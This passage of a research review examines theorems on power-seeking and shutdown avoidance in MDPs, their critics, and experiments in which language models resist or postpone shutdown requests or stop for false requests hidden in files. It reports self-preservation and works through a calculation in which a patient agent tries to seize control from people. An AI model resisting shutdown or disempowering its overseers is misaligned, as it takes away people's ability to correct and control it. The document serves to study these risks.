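The average criterion misses this gain because it is finite.

The risk also limits how farsighted the agent can be. We can read discounting as a constant chance of death, so as γ approaches 1, the agent ranks policies as an agent with discount factor 1 − ε would without the risk. In the earlier corridor example, going on was optimal only for γ above 0.9895, so even a perfectly patient agent facing this risk should go on only if ε is below about 1.05%.

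Because of this equivalence, some of the counting results still hold. If the agent can reach any of n living 1-cycles in one step, and the rewards are continuous and IID, shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1), the same as without the risk. For longer routes, if the options match closely enough, we can remove the risk, set the discount factor to 1 − ε, and use Turner and colleagues' result that holds at every discount factor.

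An agent that can reduce the risk has a limited reason to do so. Halving ε in the example doubles the gain from staying on, from about 100 to about 200 units of reward, so the agent should give up at most about 100 units to do it. As before, a patient enough agent would give up any finite amount of reward to remove the risk completely.

In the post *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner mentions hardware failures and gamma rays but considers them not worth modelling over the timescales on which people train policies. That is reasonable for training, since a risk of one in a billion per step gives a run of a million steps only a 0.1% chance of failing. But as γ approaches 1, the agent's effective horizon grows without bound, so even this tiny risk determines every RSD.

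### States that record the whole history

The same post quotes an objection about a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions always lead to different states, so the graph is a tree and no path returns to an earlier state. If the history stops after a fixed number of steps and the agent stays in its last state forever, we can count final states instead of cycles.

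With b actions available at each of T steps, there are bᵀ endings, and each first action leads to the same number of them. If the endings' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each first action is therefore equally likely to be best, with probability 1/b.

Whether the branching is equal depends on what the log records after a shutdown. For example, a sales chatbot sends three messages, choosing between two texts each time. If the first is rude, the customer closes the browser window.

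- If the state includes messages sent to the closed window, a rude start and a polite start lead to four endings each, and each is best with probability 1/2.
- If the state leaves them out, a rude start leads to one ending and a polite start to four, so being polite is best with probability 4/5.

Turner gives a larger example in a later post. An agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what the webcam shows. The table compares dying with flipping the second pixel, for a four-pixel image.

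| What the agent's goal depends on | Endings after dying | Endings after flipping the second pixel | Guaranteed majority for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | about 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | none |

Turner gives 16 endings in the first row, one for every possible image of four pixels, but the agent can reach only half of these images. It must flip exactly one pixel per step, so 50 flips can change the number of black pixels only by an even number.

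The physical situation is the same in all three rows. In the last row, a dead agent can still choose which useless actions to attempt, and the goal may assign a different value to each sequence of attempts. Turner concludes that optimal policies for such goals tend to look like random twitching.

### An agent that only outputs text

A critic and Turner argued online about a related case, in which a chatbot sells things in a world as complicated as ours. The state gives the position of every atom. The chatbot's messages appear at each step without any computer inside this world running it, so nobody can switch it off. The critic also assumed that different sequences of messages always lead to different states, which makes the graph a tree with equal branching.

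The critic thought the usual arguments about instrumental convergence should still apply. If the reward is the money that customers pay, the best message might be one that hacks a customer's computer, spreads to other computers and stops people from interfering. The critic also pointed out that a modeller can add an action log to any environment without changing anything else, and found it absurd that this could make instrumental convergence disappear.

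Turner replied that a complicated world with people in it is not enough to make most goals favour taking over the world. Nothing that happens in this world can affect the agent's ability to output text, so the environment has the same structure as one in which the agent just writes a string into slot t at step t. If most goals favoured a takeover in the first environment, most would have to favour particular strings in the second, which Turner considered absurd. A single reward function that favours a takeover doesn't show a general tendency.

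Turner distinguished two ways of choosing rewards for an environment with an action log. The first is to draw IID rewards for the states of the original environment and then add the log. These reward functions ignore the log, so the optimal policies stay the same and most of them still avoid shutdown. The second is to add the log first and draw a separate reward for every combination of world state and log, which removes the tendency to avoid shutdown.

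The critic answered that the relevant goals are those people are likely to give an AI system, with more weight on simple ones, and that few of these would depend on a log that is a tiny part of the world. The critic added that a security camera could also serve as a log, as could any physics in which the present state reveals all past actions. Turner replied that a camera cannot record the choices of an agent that has already been destroyed, while the log somehow keeps recording them. But Turner agreed that real goals have a lot of structure, and still expected instrumental convergence in practice.

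Both sides agreed that equal branching gives equal counts but disagreed about which reward functions to count. In the three-message example, the critic's concern supports 4/5, since messages to a closed window cannot affect sales. To show that most simple goals favour a takeover, we would still need to know which outcomes each message can bring about in the world and how many of those outcomes the goals distinguish.

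### Infinitely many states

If the log never ends, there are infinitely many states, and the agent visits each at most once. Each state's share shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the limiting shares do not add up to 1 and there is no RSD.

An average-optimal policy may not exist either. For example, a robot might be able to keep enlarging its workshop, which earns no reward, or stop and settle there forever. If it settles after k steps of enlarging, it gets a reward of k/(k + 1) per step from then on, which is 0.9 after nine steps and 0.99 after 99. Settling later always gives a higher average reward, but the robot gets nothing if it never settles.

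With discounting, the robot does best to settle after about 1/√(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.9999. The best time to settle keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. Blackwell's proof that such a policy exists relies on there being finitely many policies, and here there are infinitely many.

If shutdown gives a reward of 0.95 per step, settling after 20 steps gives a higher average reward, about 0.952. Shutting down is therefore never the best choice, although no other choice is best either.

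A standard textbook condition guarantees that an average-optimal policy exists in environments with countably many states, finitely many actions in each, and bounded rewards. It requires some state that the agent reaches from every other state under every policy, with an expected travel time that never exceeds a fixed bound. The workshop example does not meet this condition because a robot that has settled never goes anywhere else.

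In an environment with permanent shutdown, only shutdown could be that state. A constant risk ε of shutdown at each step makes it so, because the expected time until shutdown is then at most 1/ε. An average-optimal policy then exists, but only trivially, because every policy is average-optimal. The risk helps more with Blackwell optimality. If shutdown gives a reward of 0 and the workshop robot faces a risk of one in 10,000 at every step, it should settle after about 100 steps, however patient it is.

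Shutdown can also have a positive probability of being optimal when the agent has infinitely many other futures. Suppose a running agent chooses between two new states at every step, forever, and all rewards are uniform on [0, 1] and IID. It averages 2/3 if it always chooses the higher immediate reward, but can average about 0.815 by planning further ahead. (Among the 2ᵗ paths of length t, the best average is close to the level that a single random path reaches with probability 2⁻ᵗ.) This optimal average is practically the same for every draw of the rewards, so shutdown is best when its own reward exceeds about 0.815, which has a probability of about 18.5%. If the alternatives to shutdown were instead five ordinary 1-cycles, the probability would be slightly lower, at 1/6.

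In this example, the agent adds up a reward from each state, and no single state matters much in the long run. In the webcam example, a goal could assign any value to a complete sequence of images, and each extra sequence counted as much as an extra 1-cycle.

The orbit comparison has a separate problem when there are infinitely many states. An orbit can then have infinitely many members, and two infinite sets can have the same size even if one contains the other, so "at least as many members" is no longer a useful definition of "most".

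### Grouping states into coarser ones

One fix is to group states that differ only in certain details, so that the groups can recur even though the states don't. For example, dropping the time from "in the workshop at noon on 5 March 2030" leaves "in the workshop", which can happen any number of times. The simplification is exact if all the states in a group have the same reward and, for each action, the same probability of leading to each group. The groups then form an ordinary MDP, and if there are finitely many of them, the theorem on cycles applies.

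But the permutations now apply to the rewards of groups rather than those of detailed states. Suppose shutdown is one detailed state and the workshop group contains a million. If shutdown has reward 1 and the workshop has reward 0, only one detailed state has reward 1. Swapping the two groups' rewards gives a million detailed states reward 1, which no permutation of the original detailed rewards could do. Counting permutations of the groups therefore makes a new assumption about which goals deserve equal weight, and the symmetry of the detailed model does not justify it.

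The grouping also has to be accurate over very long periods. A robot's parts might have a one in 10,000 chance of wearing out at each step. At γ = 0.99 the agent looks about a hundred steps ahead, and a model that ignores wear is wrong only about 1% of the time over that period, so it may be good enough. At γ = 0.999999 the agent looks about a million steps ahead, and the same model is badly wrong. A coarse model is most useful when the agent is patient enough for cycles to matter, but not so patient that the changes the model ignores become likely within the agent's horizon.

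An online review of Turner's informal essay suggests how a modeller should choose the groups, as part of a broader criticism. The reviewer praised the essay's definition of power but considered unstructured MDPs a bad model for instrumental convergence, because they treat the whole world as one indivisible state. That makes it hard to describe resources, agents competing for the same things, or which parts of the world an agent controls and cares about. Any action that changes anything moves the agent to a different state, and the model has no way to represent a change as small.

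The reviewer preferred a network of variables, some of which the agent sets. In a real-time strategy game, for example, players build and destroy many units, but over long periods a few resource counts largely determine what they can still do. More generally, only a few of the variables near an agent may affect anything far away, so agents with distant goals would compete to control them. We could study this property of the world before specifying any agent.

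The reviewer's proposal would also give a reason to group states that have the same resource counts, instead of leaving the choice to the modeller's taste. Turner accepted the criticism and compared the theorems to results in algebra that derive facts about an object's internal structure from its size alone. Such results are useful, but someone still has to find out the size. Turner also noted that some agents, such as one that values all outcomes equally, would not care even about the few variables that matter at a distance. The proposal remains a sketch, and neither Turner nor the reviewer derived a new count of reward functions from it.

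### Counting outcomes at a fixed time

Turner and Tadepalli used a different fix for Montezuma's Revenge. They chose a time, such as step 1,000, and counted the outcomes the agent could have brought about by then. This works whether or not the game ever repeats itself. Dying early still leaves fewer possible screens, so the theorem on multiple permutations implies that the agent avoids it under most permutations of its objective.

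The method also works with coarser outcomes. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, an agent gets a reward at the end of the game for each item it holds. It can finish with nothing or a key if it stays in the first room, and it can also finish with a sword or both items if it explores three more rooms. They assume that the two items have different positive rewards. They argue that an algorithm that trains agents to stay must do so because the key has the higher reward, so swapping the two rewards would make the agents leave. An optimal agent would leave even without the swap, because both items together are always worth more than the key alone.

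A drawback of fixing the time is that an agent whose goal concerns only the screen at step 1,000 has no reason to avoid shutdown at step 1,001. A later deadline gives the agent reason to stay on longer, but the modeller still has to choose that deadline.

Tarsney's finite decision trees also have no cycles. Tarsney notes that the earlier theorems usually assume a goal that adds up discounted rewards over time, whereas in the trees only the final outcome has a utility. If a robot in such a tree needs 1,000 steps to reach the workshop and faces a constant 0.1% risk at each step, it arrives with probability 37%. As in the earlier case of risky escape, trying is still better than shutting down at once if the workshop has the higher utility.

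Two branches of such a tree can also lead to the same outcome, so equal branching doesn't imply equal numbers of outcomes. In the chatbot example, all the messages sent to the closed window could lead to the single outcome "no sale". But if the agent's goal depends on those messages, they have to be part of the outcome, and the numbers of outcomes are equal again.

Finite deadlines also help when the agent cannot see the whole state. A camera may show the same picture in two different corridors, so the current picture is not enough to predict the next one. A participant in the discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* recommends using the agent's entire history of interaction as the state. A practical argument for finite MDPs, made in another comment there, is that they make it easier to prove limits on how much reward an agent loses while learning. Turner has similarly said that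 starting with more complicated environments would have taken a lot of extra time for little benefit.

Turner came to think that the theorems were not specific to MDPs. They apply whenever an agent chooses from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes and maximises expected utility. A complete history of observations can serve as an outcome, and there are finitely many histories if there is a deadline and a finite number of possible observations. If the observations are deterministic, each plan leads to one history, and the utilities of any two histories can be swapped.

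As with RSDs, randomness can prevent this exchange. A reader asked Turner about a version of the webcam example in which one first move also makes an orange or purple light appear at random, while the other makes a red, green or blue one appear. Every plan that starts with the orange-or-purple move gives two histories a probability of 1/2 each, and every plan that starts with the other move gives three histories a probability of 1/3 each. Turner agreed that the theorems do not cover such cases.

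Without a deadline, the set of histories is infinite. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem does not require a finite environment, because it permutes only a finite list of items, such as the rewards for different objects in a game. But they write that they do not yet see how to apply it to environments that are both partially observable and infinite.

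## From the theorem to claims about AI systems

In their closing discussion, Turner and colleagues go beyond their result that average-optimal policies tend to avoid permanent shutdown. They write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment.

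The argument about avoiding the shutdown state extends easily to preventing deactivation. Suppose we add to the eight-state environment a person who will switch the agent off at the next step unless the agent blocks the switch. Doing nothing leads only to shutdown, while blocking keeps both rooms available. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that blocking is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. This assumes that blocking always works and that the model describes the real situation.

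The conjecture about resources has much less support. The theorems concern a single agent, and other people or machines appear only in the transition probabilities. For example, suppose a robot has to decide once and for all whether to take a village's water supply. If it takes the water, it can reach six 1-cycles. If it doesn't, the villagers go on making useful things, and the robot can reach n other 1-cycles. With continuous IID rewards, taking the water is optimal with probability 6/(6 + n). This probability falls as the villagers' help gives the robot more options, from 75% for n = 2 to 37.5% for n = 10.

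Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower others. They caution in their conclusion, "Our results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power." Turner was bolder in the abstract of the 2022 dissertation, writing that a deployed agent "would very probably resist correction" because most agent goals conflict with ours. That premise does not come from the theorems, which contain no human goals.

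### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence depends on the premise that many intelligent agents would pursue some aims far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems support a different premise, that an agent already pursuing such aims would resist being switched off. Thorstad calls the gap between these premises "premise shifting". The second premise is a reply to people who say we could just turn a dangerous machine off, but it doesn't explain why the machine would be dangerous.

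Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. One is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can. Thorstad replies, citing Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. How strongly the agent wants resources also matters. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too.

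The other way is to cite the theorems' description of agents as seeking power. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or protect whales.

Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent their own shutdown. The best reply to the objection builds on this concession by pointing out that people who can switch off a machine can usually also repair a broken switch or cut the power. Disabling one switch therefore leaves a lasting risk of shutdown, which gives a patient agent a reason to disempower those people.

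Suppose people shut an agent down permanently with probability 0.001 at every step. The agent can make one attempt to take control from them, which has a 0.1 probability of success. If it succeeds, the risk of shutdown ends. If it fails, they shut the agent down at once. The agent receives 1 more unit of reward per step when running than when off. The table shows the expected gain of each choice over immediate shutdown.

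| γ | Leave people in control | Try to take control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 499 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 908 | 1,000 |
| 0.99999 | 989 | 10,000 |

A sufficiently patient agent makes the attempt even though it will probably fail. This agrees with Tarsney's view that convergence results are more predictive for agents with a chance of near-absolute power, although Tarsney does not try to defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk.

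The calculation assumes that the agent has no safer way to reduce the risk and that its reward does not depend on what happens to people. An agent whose goal gives weight to people governing themselves could prefer being shut down with people in control to running without them in control. The reply therefore makes disempowerment a plausible consequence of avoiding shutdown for some goals and environments. This is still a separate argument, as Thorstad says it must be, and its assumptions do not follow from counting cycles.

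### Turner's later judgement

In May 2023, Turner judged *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the same verdict he gave the later post about larger majorities. His main complaint about *Seeking Power* is that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

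The essay treats a reward function as the agent's goal. Turner came to see reward as a signal that changes a network during training by strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded actions. The trained network does not necessarily pursue reward, or even represent it. For example, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of every level, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The optimal policy for the training reward would have been a poor predictor of this behavior.

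A critic had raised a related objection in an earlier online exchange, arguing that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic argued that the best possible human brain for reproductive success would probably contain vast knowledge at birth, but that this doesn't help anyone predict what people do. The critic also expected that a new network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. Turner replied that it made sense to understand optimal behaviour before studying agents that fall short of it, but later called not listening to the critic on this point a serious error.

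Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans by comparing outcomes they care about, such as how many diamonds each plan would produce. On this reading, we should permute the values the agent itself assigns to outcomes, not the rewards its designers used in training. Turner also thinks the later work with Tadepalli is more likely to apply to real systems, since it does not assume optimal policies. But neither set of theorems shows whether training produces an agent with such values, or which values it would have.

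### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to bring training into the argument. They assume the agent learns a goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that all such goals are equally likely. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would both qualify.

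The agent then meets a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and where it can reach only states it never saw in training. Training does not constrain the rewards of these states, so a goal that fits the training data still fits after any permutation of those rewards.

The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which is a state that some policy is certain to return to. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent receives the shutdown reward at every step, but in Krakovna and Kramar's it receives the reward only once. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5, the agent could instead reach a workshop ten steps later and stay there for a reward of 0.1 per step, and nothing else gives any reward. At γ = 0.9, the discounted visits to the workshop add up to 3.49.

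| | Shut down | Go to the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 5 | 0.35 |
| After the swap | 0.1 | 17.4 |

The swap makes shutdown suboptimal whenever the discounted visits add up to more than 1, which in this example requires γ above about 0.835. If n recurrent states meet this condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states. The proof also requires that no reward is negative, because otherwise repeated visits could make a state worse than shutdown.

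Rewarding shutdown only once already favours continued operation. At γ = 0.99, the discounted visits to the workshop add up to 90.4, so even under the original goal the workshop is worth 9.0 and shutdown 5. As γ approaches 1, shutdown stays optimal only for goals that give no reward to any recurrent state the agent can be sure of reaching.

The proof does not account for one such case, in which a goal gives zero reward to everything in the new situation, including shutdown. All the options then tie, so swapping rewards changes nothing. An agent that cares only about things it encountered in training could have a goal like this.

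Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Under that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is no more likely to walk away from an unattended albino snake than to steal it. Thorstad argues that modern systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of n/(n + 1), but a weaker reason to expect safe behaviour, since the CoinRun agent also applied a general feature to a new case, but not the one its designers intended.

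### Experiments with language models

Researchers have also directly tested whether trained models accept shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on research into AI "scheming", describes refusal to shut down as one proxy for power-seeking.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

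In a follow-up, DeepMind researchers tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when they added an explanation of how to carry out the shutdown. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after learning it would be replaced, so confusion about the instructions is a better explanation of these results.

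Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models in a wider range of situations. They took recordings of AI agents doing software work, cut each one off at a random point and inserted a request to shut down. The model being tested could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The 63,000 tests used 50 recordings from each of three collections, with six versions of the request and ten positions per recording.

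The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three collections. The 3.6% figure is for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. On these tasks, Biyani and colleagues also tried requests without a signature check, and false requests hidden in the files the agent was reading.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden false request |
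|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In tests without a signature check, much of the apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable caution about who is giving the order. But some models kept working even after confirming the signature. Kimi K3 postponed one verified shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". In the tests with a signature check, the models complied most often when the request said the task had been cancelled, which left them nothing to finish. This fits LeCun's point about the coffee robot.

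These results neither confirm nor refute the theorem. The theorem is about optimal policies for many reward functions, whereas the experiments use a few models with non-optimal policies and unknown goals, if they have any. The theorem allows any particular goal to favour shutdown, and developers train their models to follow instructions, so GPT-5.6-Sol's near-perfect compliance is consistent with it. A model that always resisted wouldn't confirm the theorem either, since it might just have a habit of finishing tasks.

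The tests also measure something narrower than avoiding shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would count as fully compliant. They tested only goals stated in the instructions, not goals a model might have acquired in training. A model that agrees to stop also ends only one session, while the theorem concerns permanent shutdown.

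Experiments in small grid worlds come closer to the theorem because the researchers know the environment and the reward. Thorstad describes one by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In Thorstad's illustration, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces agents that press it to collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues changed the reward so that agents learned to choose between short and long games nearly at random, while collecting close to the most coins possible in whichever length they chose. Thorstad objects that such agents give up coins whenever a longer game would have let them collect more.

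A closer test would be to permute the rewards of the squares, train an agent on each version and count how many agents avoid shutdown. The count for optimal policies has already been proved, so any difference would show how far the trained agents fall short of optimal behaviour.
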